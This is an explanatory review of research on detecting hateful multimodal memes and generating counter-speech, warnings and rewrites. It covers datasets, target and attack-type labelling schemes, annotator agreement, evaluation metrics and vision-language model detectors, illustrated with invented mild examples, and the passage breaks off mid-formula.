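# Hateful Meme Detection and Generated Counter-Speech

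## What hateful memes are and what a system that answers them must do

A meme is a picture with a short caption that people copy, alter and share, mostly as a joke. A hateful meme directly or indirectly attacks people for a characteristic that hate-speech rules protect, such as race, religion, sex, disability or nationality. Hateful memes are hard to detect automatically because the attack often comes from the combination of image and text, and a harmless sentence over a harmless photograph can be an insult. Researchers have built systems that decide whether a meme is hateful, and some newer systems also name the group under attack, classify the kind of attack and write text meant to reduce the harm.

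Much of this research uses the definition of hate speech in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), which presents a dataset from Facebook's AI laboratory of 10,000 memes, each labelled hateful or not. The paper defines hate speech as a "direct or indirect attack on people based on characteristics" that include race, ethnicity, nationality, immigration status, religion, caste, disability, disease, sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. An attack is violent or dehumanising speech (such as comparing people to animals or objects), a statement that a group is inferior, or a call to exclude or segregate it. Mocking a hate crime also counts as hate speech.

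The definition has two exceptions. An attack on an individual, famous or not, is not hateful unless it is based on a protected characteristic. An attack on a group that perpetrates hate, such as a terrorist organisation, is not hateful either. But equating such an organisation with everyone of an ethnicity is hateful, so applying the definition takes some knowledge of the world.

### An example

For example, an invented and fairly mild meme pairs a photograph of a man in a wheelchair at the foot of a staircase with the caption "some people just don't make the effort". The photograph alone is harmless, and a sports coach might post the caption alone. Together they mock disabled people by treating the man's inability to climb the stairs as laziness.

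The wheelchair meme is a borderline case under the definition, which mentions mockery only in connection with hate crimes. The meme contains no violence or call for exclusion, so it counts as hateful only if it qualifies as an implied statement of inferiority. Kiela and colleagues did count such memes as hateful. They sorted a sample of their hateful memes into twelve classes of attack, and "mocking disability" made up 6% of the sample.

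An offensive meme is not hateful unless it attacks people for a protected characteristic. A caption that calls a politician an idiot, for example, is only offensive. Kiela and colleagues considered labelling memes as hateful, offensive or normal, but decided against it because the line between hateful and offensive is murky and the resulting labels are less useful to moderators. Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) instructed the annotators of *AHA-Memes*, a collection of 5,000 Arabic memes, to label an insulting meme "not hateful" if it has no protected target.

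A single yes-or-no label hides the difference between a meme's tone and its content. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 2,030 of the Facebook memes for each separately. It defines incivility as a rude or dismissive tone, and intolerance as content that attacks groups or threatens pluralism. Of the memes, 31% were both uncivil and intolerant, 13% were only uncivil, and 6% were only intolerant. The wheelchair meme contains no rude words, so a filter that looks for bad language would miss it. It could belong to that 6%, though "dismissive" is a broad term and another annotator might well disagree.

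### Benign confounders

A benign confounder is a harmless meme made by changing only the image or only the text of a hateful one. Putting the wheelchair meme's caption over a photograph of a man asleep on a sofa makes it a harmless joke about laziness. Keeping the wheelchair photograph but changing the caption to "some buildings just don't make the effort" makes the complaint about the architect.

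Kiela and colleagues had annotators make such confounders because a classifier can otherwise score well through shortcuts. If words like "black" or "white" appear more often in hateful memes, a program can learn the words and ignore the pictures. A program that reads only captions must give the wheelchair meme and the sofa meme the same answer, so it gets one wrong. In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only in the combination of image and text, 10% are hateful in one part alone, 20% are confounders with a new image, 20% are confounders with a new text, and 10% are unrelated harmless memes. Because the confounders with a new image keep the original caption, "dishwasher", a word some memes use to demean women, is among the most frequent words in both those harmless memes and the hateful combinations.

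*Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) collects memes in which a single phrase or visual detail decides the label. Swapping one phrase for "the mosque" turned a harmless meme into an implied threat against Muslims. In another, similar to the wheelchair meme, a bland caption became a taunt about being unable to run when paired with an image of an obviously old woman. The paper counts that meme as hateful, although age is not among the characteristics that Kiela and colleagues listed, so datasets differ even on who can be a target.

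### From label to answer

A complete system must produce four outputs for the wheelchair meme. The label is "hateful". The target, the group or person under attack, is disabled people. The attack type is mocking, which Kmainasi and colleagues define as joking about, undermining, belittling or disparaging a group. The fourth output is mitigation text, which is any generated text meant to reduce the meme's harm.

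Finding the target takes more than listing what is in the picture. *HarmTrace* (2026), a benchmark for this step, separates the target from figures that appear as background, metaphor or supposed perpetrator. It records a phrase from the caption only if the caption mentions the target outright, and a region of the image only if the image depicts the target. In the wheelchair meme, the caption never mentions disability, so the benchmark records no phrase, only the region showing the man in the wheelchair. The staircase counts as context, even though the joke depends on it.

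A label alone would be enough to remove a hateful post, but it is a poor basis for answering one. Moderators need more than a label too. *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which, to work efficiently, they needed to know the type of attack and why the post was flagged. A model can also label a meme correctly for the wrong reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a racist meme that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini correctly called hateful, while criticizing a neutral stock phrase in the caption and missing the hateful part. The label would count as correct in an accuracy score, but a public reply based on that reasoning would criticize the neutral phrase and leave the hateful part unanswered.

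If the system misclassifies a meme, the mistake carries through to the later steps. For example, if it calls the wheelchair meme harmless, it writes no answer. Yet *PEST* (Rizwan, Swain and colleagues, 2026) observes that earlier work on explaining and answering memes told the system in advance that the meme was hateful. Such tests give better results than a platform could expect, because a platform does not know the label beforehand.

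### Three kinds of mitigation text

Mitigation text can take three forms, which differ in their readers and their timing.

| Form | Who reads it | When | For the wheelchair meme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reply | The poster and everyone following the thread | After posting | "He can't climb stairs, and effort has nothing to do with it. The building needs a ramp." |
| Private warning | Only the person about to post | Before posting | "This caption makes fun of a man for using a wheelchair. Do you still want to post it?" |
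| Rewrite | The person about to post, then everyone who sees the new version | Before posting | The same photograph with "some buildings just don't make the effort" |

Counter-speech is a public reply that disputes hate speech or supports the people it attacks. The survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) describes it as non-aggressive and informed, using other viewpoints, factual rebuttals or arguments that calm the exchange. The readers of counter-speech include bystanders, who may matter more than the poster.

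Only the person posting sees a private warning. *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021) reports the best-known trial, a randomised experiment with ordinary text posts on Twitter. A prompt asked people to reconsider before they sent something offensive. They cancelled the post 9% of the time and revised it 22% of the time. Only 37% of the revisions were less offensive, so about 8% of all prompts led to a milder post, and presumably about seven in ten posts went out unchanged. People who received prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets overall, a modest effect from an inexpensive measure.

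A rewrite is a changed version of the meme with the hateful part removed. It is in effect a benign confounder made for the poster instead of a test set. The system in *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (Van and Wu, 2025) first checks whether the hate lies in the image, the text or only the combination, and then replaces the offending part. Human judges found 434 of its 631 rewrites of 490 hateful memes (68.8%) both free of hate and coherent, compared with 41.8% for a version that chose at random whether to replace the image or the text. If the hate lies only in the combination, as in the wheelchair meme, a sensible replacement for either part should in theory remove it. The judges still found hate in 50 of the 282 rewrites of such memes.

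Research on memes uses the word *intervention* for a short text saying why a meme should not be shared. *MemeGuard* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2024) introduced the task with a sample intervention that calls mocking someone's intelligence hurtful and asks for kindness. That meme is bullying, and would not normally be hateful under the Facebook definition. *MemeSense* (Adak, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) treats an intervention as a description of why an image can or cannot go on social media. Rizwan and colleagues place the intervention before posting and say it tells the user what is wrong with sharing the meme, whereas an explanation shows how the model reached its label. The same sentence could often serve as a public reply or a private warning, so results on interventions do not by themselves show who the intended reader was.

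Removal differs from all three because the platform takes the meme down without having to persuade anyone. A public reply leaves the meme up and adds to it, and a warning or a rewrite leaves the decision with the person posting. Jha and colleagues present counter-speech as a remedy that teaches people about the consequences of their words while respecting free speech, but a determined poster can ignore it. The harm from a mistake also differs. If the system mistakes the sofa meme for a hateful one, removal takes down a harmless joke and a public reply accuses its author in front of others, whereas a private warning wastes a few seconds.

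### Models and measures

Most current systems use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. It converts the image into the same kind of units it uses for words, and a large language model processes both together. Because the output is text, one model can label the meme, name its target and draft the reply. In the explain-then-detect method, the model writes its reasoning before it gives the label.

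Few-shot prompting, one of three main ways to adapt a general VLM to memes, adds a handful of labelled examples to the model's instructions without changing the model itself. Prompting without examples is called zero-shot. The choice of examples matters. Chowdhury and colleagues found that LLaVA-7B, a small open model, recognised a Holocaust joke as hateful without examples, but described it as a harmless old photograph after being given three examples unrelated to such imagery.

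Fine-tuning goes further and adjusts the model's internal numbers by training it on many memes with their correct answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't need an example answer to copy. The model writes several answers to the same meme, a program scores each one, and training makes the better answers more likely. Mei and colleagues give points for the required format and for a correct label. They also make a smaller adjustment for decisiveness, adding points when the reasoning leads to a confident right answer and subtracting them when it leads to a confident wrong one. They found that a yes-or-no reward gave too little information to teach good reasoning, so they first trained the model on targets and attack types.

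To compare systems, researchers mostly use F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many hateful items a system finds with how many flagged items are hateful. Suppose 40 memes out of 100 are hateful, and a system flags 30 memes, of which 24 really are hateful. The other 6 are false positives, harmless memes that the system calls hateful. The 16 hateful memes it missed are false negatives. Precision, the share of flagged memes that are hateful, is 24 out of 30, or 80%. Recall, the share of hateful memes that the system finds, is 24 out of 40, or 60%. Then

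F1 = 2 × 80 × 60 / (80 + 60) ≈ 68.6.

F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. A system that correctly flagged one meme and no others would have a precision of 100% but an F1 of about 5. Many papers report macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 for hateful memes and the F1 for harmless ones. In this example, the F1 for harmless memes is 83.1 and the macro-F1 is 75.8.

The Arabic memes show why accuracy can mislead. On the 1,000 test memes of Kmainasi and colleagues, a program that called everything harmless would be right 66.3% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 39.9. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, reached a macro-F1 of 64.3 with no examples, 70.8 with five similar memes in its prompt and 76.8 after fine-tuning. Most of the gain came from catching more of the hateful memes, with recall rising from 32% to 45% and then 66%.

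All these scores treat human labels as the truth, and people disagree. Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than guessing. When Herrmann and colleagues labelled tone, their two experts agreed on 88% of memes, a kappa of 0.77. One of the experts and a trained non-expert agreed on 71%, a kappa of 0.39. When two labels are used about equally often, guessing alone gives about 50% agreement, so 71% is less than halfway from guessing to full agreement.

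Kiela and colleagues measured annotator agreement on hatefulness at a kappa of 0.68, which they call moderate, and a new group of annotators matched the final labels 84.7% of the time. Kmainasi and colleagues report 0.91 for the same yes-or-no question, but their memes are different and contain no purpose-made confounders, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean their annotators were better. Agreement in their data fell to 0.75 when annotators had to name the type of attack.

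## How targets and kinds of attack are classified

How well annotators agree depends partly on the categories they can choose from, and researchers have drawn up several sets. Most sets classify hateful memes by whom they attack, how they attack, or both. Anyone writing a reply needs to know the target and the kind of attack to defend the right people and answer the actual insult.

### The Facebook categories

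Kiela and colleagues made a first attempt to classify a small part of their Facebook memes by target and type of attack. They found attacks on nine protected categories and could label one meme as attacking several of them. But they gave each meme only one type of attack, and they warned that their list of types was not exhaustive.

*Findings of the WOAH 5 Shared Task on Fine Grained Hateful Memes* (Mathias, Nie and colleagues, 2021) presents a fuller set of labels for a shared task, a competition in which several teams build systems for the same data. Three professional moderators re-examined each hateful Facebook meme. They could choose several protected categories and attack types, or answer "not sure", and a majority vote decided the labels.

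The five protected categories are religion, race, sex, nationality and disability. A religious group shares a belief system, so a joke that its followers will believe anything is an attack on religion. Race means a group with similar, racialised physical characteristics, so a caption implying that a man is a thief because of his skin colour is an attack on race. Sex covers physical attributes and sexual identification, as in a joke that women can't park. Nationality is the country or region people belong to, as in a joke that everyone from one country is lazy. Disability is a condition that generally makes people permanently dependent on others, on medical treatment or on equipment. The man in the wheelchair meme fits this definition, but a deaf person who uses no hearing aid fits it less well. The 2020 definition of hate speech lists caste, immigration status and disease, but none of these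 has its own category.

The seven attack types appear below, with examples about Ruritanians, an invented nationality.

| Attack type | Definition | Mild example |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising | Presenting a group as less than human, openly or by implication | A photo of Ruritanian tourists with "the herd has arrived" |
| Inferiority | Claiming that a group is worth less or matters less than others | "Never give a Ruritanian a job that needs thinking" |
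| Inciting violence | Calling for harm to a group, openly or by implication | "Somebody should slap the next Ruritanian who jumps the queue" |
| Mocking | Joking about, undermining, belittling or disparaging a group | "Ruritanian satnav: turn left, get lost, blame the map" |
| Contempt | Expressing intensely negative feelings about a group | "I can't stand Ruritanians" |
| Slurs | Referring to a group by a prejudicial term | A nickname for Ruritanians that people use only as an insult |
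| Exclusion | Advocating, planning or justifying a group's exclusion from all or part of society | "No Ruritanians at our pool" |

This scheme labels the wheelchair meme "disability" and "mocking". A moderator could add "inferiority", because the caption presents the man as worth less than people who try harder, but that label would pass the vote only if a second moderator also chose it.

Dehumanising was the most common attack in the training set, with 1,318 cases among 3,007 hateful memes, followed by inferiority (658), inciting violence (407), mocking (378), contempt (235), slurs (205) and exclusion (114). Religion and race were the most frequent targets, with about a thousand memes each, and disability the least frequent, with 255. The moderators agreed better on whom a meme attacked than on how. Mathias and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related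 to kappa that works for more than two annotators and several labels per meme. They found 0.77 for protected categories and 0.66 for attack types, the lowest value they regard as usable.

### Other sets of categories

Other collections use different categories, partly because they cover different subjects. MAMI has 11,000 memes and covers misogyny. HarMeme began with COVID-19, and a later paper on the MOMENTA detection model extended it to US politics. PrideMM has 5,063 memes on LGBTQ+ themes. Meme3W, the collection behind *HarmTrace*, draws on all three and on the Facebook memes.

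| Scheme | Subject | Classes for the target | Classes for the attack | Wheelchair meme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathias and colleagues | Any protected group | Religion, race, sex, nationality, disability | The seven types above | Disability; mocking |
| MAMI | Misogyny | None, since the target is always women | Objectification, shaming, stereotype, violence | Outside its subject |
| HarMeme | COVID-19, later also US politics | Individual, organisation, community, society | None, only levels of harmfulness | Community, or perhaps individual |
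| PrideMM | LGBTQ+ themes | A target label, with further labels for stance and humour | None | Outside its subject |
| Meme3W | Four broad groups | Group background, religion and caste, gender, health condition | None | Health condition |

HarMeme's classes describe the size of the target but not its identity. They also fit the wheelchair meme awkwardly. The photograph shows one man, but the joke applies to anyone in a wheelchair, so "community" is probably a better label than "individual". Someone writing a reply couldn't learn from either label that the issue is disability.

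MAMI has the opposite limitation. Mei and colleagues explain that a misogynistic meme can carry any combination of MAMI's four labels. These labels describe the attack, but the scheme has no labels for other targets. If the photograph showed a woman at the foot of the stairs, the caption would still attack her disability, but a MAMI annotator would have no reason to call it misogynistic.

The four Meme3W groups are broad. Group background combines race, ethnicity, nationality, regional origin and immigration status, while gender includes gender identity and sexual orientation. Health condition covers disability and disease, but also vaccination, medical treatment and public-health measures. A meme attacking a vaccination rule could share a class with the wheelchair meme, even though a rule has no protected characteristics. The group alone would be a poor basis for a reply, but the dataset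 also records the specific people under attack.

Memes also differ in how openly they attack their targets. *SAFE-MEME* (Nandi, Sharma and Chakraborty, 2024) sorts memes into explicit hate, implicit hate and benign. Explicit memes contain hateful words or phrases, whereas implicit ones, such as the wheelchair meme, are hateful only to a viewer with the relevant background knowledge. In the paper's data, hate against Black people, Jews and women was often implicit, and hate against Muslims was more often explicit.

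### Two levels of labels in AHA-Memes

In AHA-Memes, which Kmainasi and colleagues released in July 2026, an annotator first decides whether a meme is hateful. If it is, the annotator picks one or more of the seven attack types, with definitions nearly identical to those of 2021, or "other" if none fits. If it is not, the choices are humour, sarcasm and "other", so a meme cannot be labelled both not hateful and dehumanising.

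The wheelchair meme would be labelled "hateful" and "mocking", while the version with the same caption and a man asleep on a sofa would be labelled "not hateful" and "humour". Mocking and humour are close in tone but differ in who is the butt of the joke.

Of the 5,000 memes, 1,850 are hateful. Mocking appears in 1,007 of them, followed by incitement (456), dehumanisation (347), slurs (341), contempt (175), inferiority (103) and exclusion (17). The order is different in the Facebook memes. Mocking appears in 54% of the hateful Arabic memes and about 13% of the hateful Facebook ones, while dehumanisation appears in 19% of the Arabic ones and 44% of the Facebook ones. The two sets differ in language, culture and how the researchers obtained the memes. The Arabic memes came from public pages and keyword searches, whereas Kiela and colleagues had people build memes for the purpose.

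Mocking also overlaps with other types of attack, appearing in 145 of the dehumanising memes and 55 of the 103 inferiority memes. Kmainasi and colleagues obtained their kappa of 0.75 for attack types by treating each type as a separate yes-or-no question and averaging over types and pairs of annotators. Agreement on the harmless subtypes was lower, at 0.67, so annotators found it hard to tell humour from sarcasm even in memes that attacked nobody.

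### Boundary cases

AHA-Memes annotators followed two boundary rules, which exempt insults with no protected target and attacks on hate groups. Under the second rule, a reply that ridicules a neo-Nazi organisation is acceptable, however rude. *HarmTrace* has a wider exemption that also covers attacks on criminals and criminal activity.

The rule on protected targets is harder to apply. The published examples of hateful mocking include a meme about feminists, whose target the researchers list as "other" because feminism is a social movement, and a meme about a girl who was involved in a viral incident. A strict reading of the rule would seem to make both memes offensive rather than hateful, unless the annotators saw them as attacks on women. The English guidelines list caste as a protected characteristic, while the Arabic guidelines list social class, and an example of inferiority belittles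 "peasants".

The models' instructions used another definition, which counted attacks on a "political/social group" as hateful. The annotators' definition does not mention such groups, so a model that flagged a meme for attacking a political party could follow its instructions and still be marked wrong.

### How models handle the attack types

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classified attack types best in the original tests, with a macro-F1 of 34.0 over all ten labels. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 33.4 after fine-tuning, compared with 76.8 on the yes-or-no question. Kmainasi and colleagues do not give an F1 for each attack type, but they count how often the commercial models used some of the labels on the 1,000 test memes.

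| | Mocking | Contempt | Slurs | Humour | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number | 211 | 50 | 47 | 332 | 333 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 465 | 264 | 166 | 728 | 349 |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 64 | 31 | 878 | 404 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 120 | 45 | 9 | 885 | 869 |

These counts put a ceiling on each score, because F1 can also be written as

F1 = 100 × 2 × correct flags / (all flags + true cases).

Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 264 memes for contempt when only 50 showed it. Even if it caught all 50, its F1 for contempt could not exceed about 32 out of 100. Gemini 3.5 Flash has the same ceiling for slurs because it flagged only 9 memes when 47 contained them, even if all 9 were correct. A system that writes replies would accuse people of contempt they did not express when it flags too many memes, and treat slurs as ordinary jokes when it misses them.

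### What rare classes do to training and scoring

Only 10 of the 3,500 training memes carry the exclusion label. A model that never predicts exclusion is right about that label 99.7% of the time, so training hardly penalises it for missing the few real cases. Collecting more memes at random would not help much. Kmainasi and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label about 66,000 more Arabic memes, and it labelled 8 as exclusion. These memes were less likely to be hateful because the researchers had favoured likely hateful ones when choosing memes for human annotation, but exclusion is clearly scarce on the platforms they searched.

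*ArGuard Shared Task* (Alam, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that used the same memes. The best system for detecting whether a meme was hateful reached a macro-F1 of 82.3, and the best for classifying types reached 41.9. A simple baseline that read only the text scored 67.8 and 29.5. The winning system for types, by Ahmed Younis, used the usual remedies for rare classes. Younis started from an open model already adapted to Arabic memes, gave it eleven numerical outputs, one for hatefulness and one for each of the ten labels, and weighted errors on rare labels more heavily in training. Younis then averaged eight copies of the model and set a separate threshold for each label, so that a rare label could apply at a lower probability than a common one.

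Setting thresholds requires examples too, and the development set contains only four memes labelled as exclusion. The mix of labels also differs between sets, with contempt appearing in 3.1% of the training set and 7.2% of the competition's test set, and inferiority in 1.6% and 4.6%. Part of the difference may come from the labelling. Kmainasi and colleagues report that 21.4% of their full test set has more than one label, compared with 9.9% of the training set, which they attribute to the test memes having labels from three annotators. If so, the models were trained on sparser labels than those used to test them.

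Rare classes distort the scores as well. Macro-F1 gives each of the ten labels equal weight, and the competition's test set contains only three exclusion memes. A system that found one of them, with no false positives, would have an F1 of 50 for exclusion, and its macro-F1 would be 5 points higher than if it had found none. The gap between the first and second systems was 2.9 points, so one meme could reverse the ranking.

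Micro-F1 avoids this by pooling all the decisions before computing the score, but it gives more weight to common labels. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best micro-F1 in the original tests, 48.6, although it labelled 885 of the 1,000 memes as humour and 869 as sarcasm. Pooling had a similar effect in the 2021 competition, which used the area under the ROC curve, a measure on which guessing normally scores about 0.5. A program that called every meme harmless scored 0.72 on attack types, because "no attack" was one of the labels and was right for 52% of the test memes.

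Handling rare types better would not remove the most common confusion. Alam and colleagues report that the remaining errors on the yes-or-no question are concentrated in telling hateful mocking from harmless sarcasm or humour, where the answer depends on who the target is. The wheelchair and sofa memes differ in this way.

### Separating tone from content

The distinction that Herrmann and colleagues draw between incivility and intolerance comes from research in political communication, which holds that rude speech can still contribute to democratic debate, whereas intolerance threatens it even in polite language. Their scheme divides incivility into vulgarity, attacks on particular people or groups, and aspersions on institutions. Intolerance has nine subtypes:

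- threats to individual rights
- intolerance of political positions
- racism
- social or economic intolerance
- gender and sexual intolerance
- religious intolerance
- offensive stereotyping
- violent threats
- ableism, which is prejudice or mockery aimed at disabled people

The wheelchair meme is intolerant, and its subtype is ableism. Its words are civil, but the guidelines also count an image as uncivil if it targets people with mocking intent. An annotator who follows them closely would probably mark the meme as both intolerant and uncivil.

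The "intolerant" label matched the original Facebook label "hateful" on 89% of the memes, and "uncivil" matched it on 80%. Facebook had labeled 95% of the 58 ableist memes hateful, and over 90% of the memes in each of the categories for racism, religious intolerance and gender intolerance. But it had labeled only 35% of the 63 politically intolerant memes hateful, the same share as in the whole sample. A model trained on the Facebook labels therefore learns little about attacks on people for their politics. This fits the benchmark's definition of "hateful", but may surprise a platform that expects the model to catch such attacks.

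Herrmann and colleagues also found that the labels changed the kind of mistakes models made. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained to detect hateful memes, missed 58% of them and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones. Trained to detect intolerance instead, it missed 36% of intolerant memes and wrongly flagged 9% of the rest. Accuracy barely changed, from 77% to 76%, so the new labels mostly replaced missed memes with false positives. A moderator may prefer that, but the models were tested on different labels, so their error rates aren't directly comparable. Training on both sets of labels gave a clearer gain, raising accuracy on the original hateful label to 82%, or about 20 more of the 407 test memes classified correctly.

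### What a reply can correct

*Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) draws on philosophy and psychology to analyse how memes express hate. It argues that a hateful meme combines a presupposed context, which is an unstated judgement about who is good and who is bad, with a false claim. The false claim can be a caption that misdescribes the picture, or a stereotype that leads viewers to believe something untrue about a group.

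The paper's main example shows a friendly handshake between a white police officer and a Black child, under a caption that describes an arrest. The caption casts the officer as good and the child as bad. It is also false, because nobody in the picture is under arrest, and it relies on a stereotype of Black people as criminals. If the same caption accompanied a picture of police dealing with actual young offenders, it would still make that judgement but would no longer be false, and the meme would express an opinion about policing. A false claim alone is not enough either. A picture of a volcanic eruption captioned as a handout of baked potatoes is dark humour, according to the paper, because it casts no group as bad.

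The wheelchair meme has both features. It presupposes that people who make an effort are better than people who don't, and it falsely implies that the man could climb the stairs if he tried. The sofa meme presupposes the same thing, but its claim about the sleeping man is plausible, so it is classified as harmless.

The paper uses this analysis to build a detector called SHIELD. One part combines features of the image and the text to represent the presupposed judgement. Another part gives a language model the meme and a question about false claims, then uses the model's internal representation instead of its written answer. SHIELD outperformed earlier methods in the paper's tests. This is evidence that looking for presupposed judgements and false claims helps detection, but it does not establish that every hateful meme has both.

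Several of the attack types suggest otherwise. "I can't stand Ruritanians" expresses a feeling, and "No Ruritanians at our pool" is a demand. Both are hateful without stating anything false about Ruritanians. A defender of the analysis could answer that such captions still imply a falsehood, for example that Ruritanians are unpleasant company. But by that standard almost any hostile remark implies a falsehood, so the second condition no longer separates hate from other hostile remarks.

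Whether a meme makes a claim matters more for replies than for detection, because a false claim can be corrected. The reply "He can't climb stairs, and effort has nothing to do with it" answers the wheelchair meme with a fact. If the caption were only a row of laughing faces, the meme would still mock a disabled man, but it would make no claim to correct. The reply would have to object to the laughter itself or speak up for the man. Both versions get the label "mocking" under the 2021 scheme and under AHA-Memes, so the attack type alone is not enough to decide how to reply.

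### Agreement between countries

Every scheme so far assumes that a meme has one correct label. Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, tested how far people in different countries would agree on the label. They translated the captions of 300 English memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and native speakers checked the translations. At least five people in each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China then judged every meme in their own language, and the majority decided that country's label. They chose from "hate speech", "non-hate speech" and "I don't know", and did not label targets or attack types.

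On average, the labels from any two countries matched for 74% of the memes. Agreement was highest between the United States and Germany, at 78%, and lowest between the United States and India, at 67%. The labels from all five countries matched for only 44% of the memes. American annotators labeled 51% of the memes hateful, and Chinese annotators labeled 63% hateful.

Some of this disagreement is unrelated to nationality. Bui and colleagues formed random groups of annotators from all five countries, and the groups' labels agreed 79% of the time. Country therefore accounts for about 5 percentage points of disagreement on average, and 12 between the United States and India. Three of the ten pairs of countries, all involving Germany, did not differ significantly from the random groups. Individual judgement seems to matter more than culture on most memes.

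One example of the cultural effect is a meme that only the German annotators found hateful. Its caption mentions arriving in Cologne in time for New Year. On New Year's Eve 2015, people in Cologne reported hundreds of sexual offences, which set off a national argument about refugees. A reader who doesn't know this would take the caption to be about travel plans.

The researchers asked seven people with ties to both the United States and India why the two countries' labels differed. Sensitivity about minority groups and differing social norms accounted for 53.6% of the reasons. Historical context or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries accounted for another 31%, and translation errors for about 5%.

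Agreement also varied by subject, from 78% for memes about religion to 61% for memes in the LGBTQ+ category, where the United States and China agreed on only 42%. That category covers just one of the fifteen topics, transgender people, and uses three image templates, so its figures depend on a small number of memes.

For 56% of the memes, any single label will contradict the majority in at least one of the five countries. A system that matched the American majority on every meme would score 67% by the Indian labels, and some of the errors counted against it would be memes that most Indian annotators judged differently for good local reasons. Current models may already lean toward American judgments. Bui and colleagues tested five vision-language models with English instructions in 50 combinations of model, language and input, and in 42 of them the answers were closest to the American labels.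 Instructions in other languages did not remove the tendency.

High agreement within one project does not contradict this. The three annotators of AHA-Memes were trained native Arabic speakers who shared the same guidelines and applied them consistently, with a kappa of 0.91. People with other backgrounds or instructions might classify the same memes differently. The wheelchair meme might be one example, since its label depends on whether a joke about disability counts as hate, but disability was not among the fifteen topics that Bui and colleagues studied.

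## Deciding whether a meme is hateful

A detector has to give one answer even when people disagree about a meme. It usually extracts the caption, converts the image and text into numbers, combines them, and classifies the result.

### From image to label

A meme is usually a single image file, so optical character recognition (OCR) software has to convert its caption from pixels into text. The Facebook dataset supplies each caption as text, so researchers using it can skip this step. Platforms must run OCR themselves, and a misread caption affects every later step.

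An encoder then converts the image and the caption into lists of numbers called embeddings. Many detectors use CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and their captions so that a picture and a sentence with related meanings get similar embeddings. The photograph in the wheelchair meme would get an embedding close to that of "a man in a wheelchair", and the meme's caption would get one close to those of other sentences about laziness.

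Combining the image and the caption is the hard part. In general, a detector can't identify hateful memes by scoring each separately and adding the scores. Suppose caption A is hateful only with picture 1, and caption B only with picture 2. The sums for A with 1 and B with 2 must be above the threshold, while the sums for A with 2 and B with 1 must be below it. This is impossible because both pairs of sums contain the same four scores and so have the same total. Hate-CLIPper, a detector based on CLIP, instead multiplies image features by text features, so its classifier can respond to a particular pairing.

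The classifier turns the combined features into a probability that the meme is hateful, and the system flags memes above a threshold, often 50%. A lower threshold catches more hateful memes but also produces more false positives.

A VLM can do all of this in one network. A typical model cuts a 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and processes them together with the written instructions. It then assigns a probability to every word that could come next. If "yes" gets 60% and "no" gets 20%, with the rest spread over other words, the probability that the meme is hateful is 60 / (60 + 20), or 75%.

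### The Hateful Memes Challenge

Facebook released its dataset in 2020 as a benchmark and ran a public competition on it. To build the dataset, annotators took real memes from public Facebook groups and rebuilt them with licensed stock photographs. Other annotators rated the results for hatefulness. Annotators then tried to make benign confounders for the hateful ones.

The best model that Kiela and colleagues tested, VisualBERT, labelled 64.7% of the test memes correctly, 20 percentage points below human accuracy. VisualBERT processes image and text together. A model that used only the text reached 59%, and one that used only the image reached 52%. Of the 1,000 test memes, 49% were hateful, so labelling every meme harmless would have scored 51%. VisualBERT closed only about two fifths of the gap between that score and human accuracy.

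The competition ranked entries by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful meme gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Ron Zhu won with 0.845 and an accuracy of 73.2% on a new test set of 2,000 memes. Zhu combined several pretrained vision-language models and gave them extra labels for each picture. An online image service named the things and events in it, and a face classifier labeled the apparent race and gender of the people. These labels provide some of the background knowledge needed to understand the memes. But the race and gender labels could also teach a model to treat a meme as hateful merely because it shows a particular group.

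### Looking up similar memes

Training a model once is a poor fit for memes, because new ones keep appearing. A system can instead compare each new meme with the most similar ones in a labelled database, which lets moderators update the system by adding examples. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such a system, RA-HMD, which they describe in *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection*. They attached a small network to a VLM to convert the model's final internal state into an embedding, and a small classifier to predict the label from that embedding.

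Training has two stages. Stage 1 adjusts the VLM and both components on labelled memes. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable numbers and leaves the original model unchanged. The training minimises

loss = −log(probability of the correct word) − log(probability of the correct label),

where the VLM supplies the probability of the word "hateful" or "benign" and the classifier supplies the probability of the label. If the classifier gives a hateful meme a probability of 80%, its part of the loss is 0.22. At 20% it is 1.61, so confident mistakes cost the most.

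Stage 2 freezes the VLM and trains only the two small components, with the aim of arranging the embeddings so that neighbours share a label. For each training meme, the system finds a very similar meme with the same label and a very similar one with the opposite label. It then minimises

loss = −log(e^s₊ / (e^s₊ + e^s₋)),

where s₊ is the similarity to the meme with the same label and s₋ the similarity to the other. The classifier's part of the loss from stage 1 stays in as well.

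The sofa meme is an ideal opposite example for the wheelchair meme because they have the same caption. Suppose their similarity is 0.9, while the wheelchair meme's similarity to another hateful joke about disability is 0.3. The loss is then 1.04. Training pushes the sofa meme away from the wheelchair meme and pulls the other joke closer. If the two similarities swapped, the loss would fall to 0.44.

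When a new meme arrives, the system retrieves its nearest neighbours from the database, and each one votes with a weight equal to its similarity:

probability of hate = σ(sum of ±similarity),

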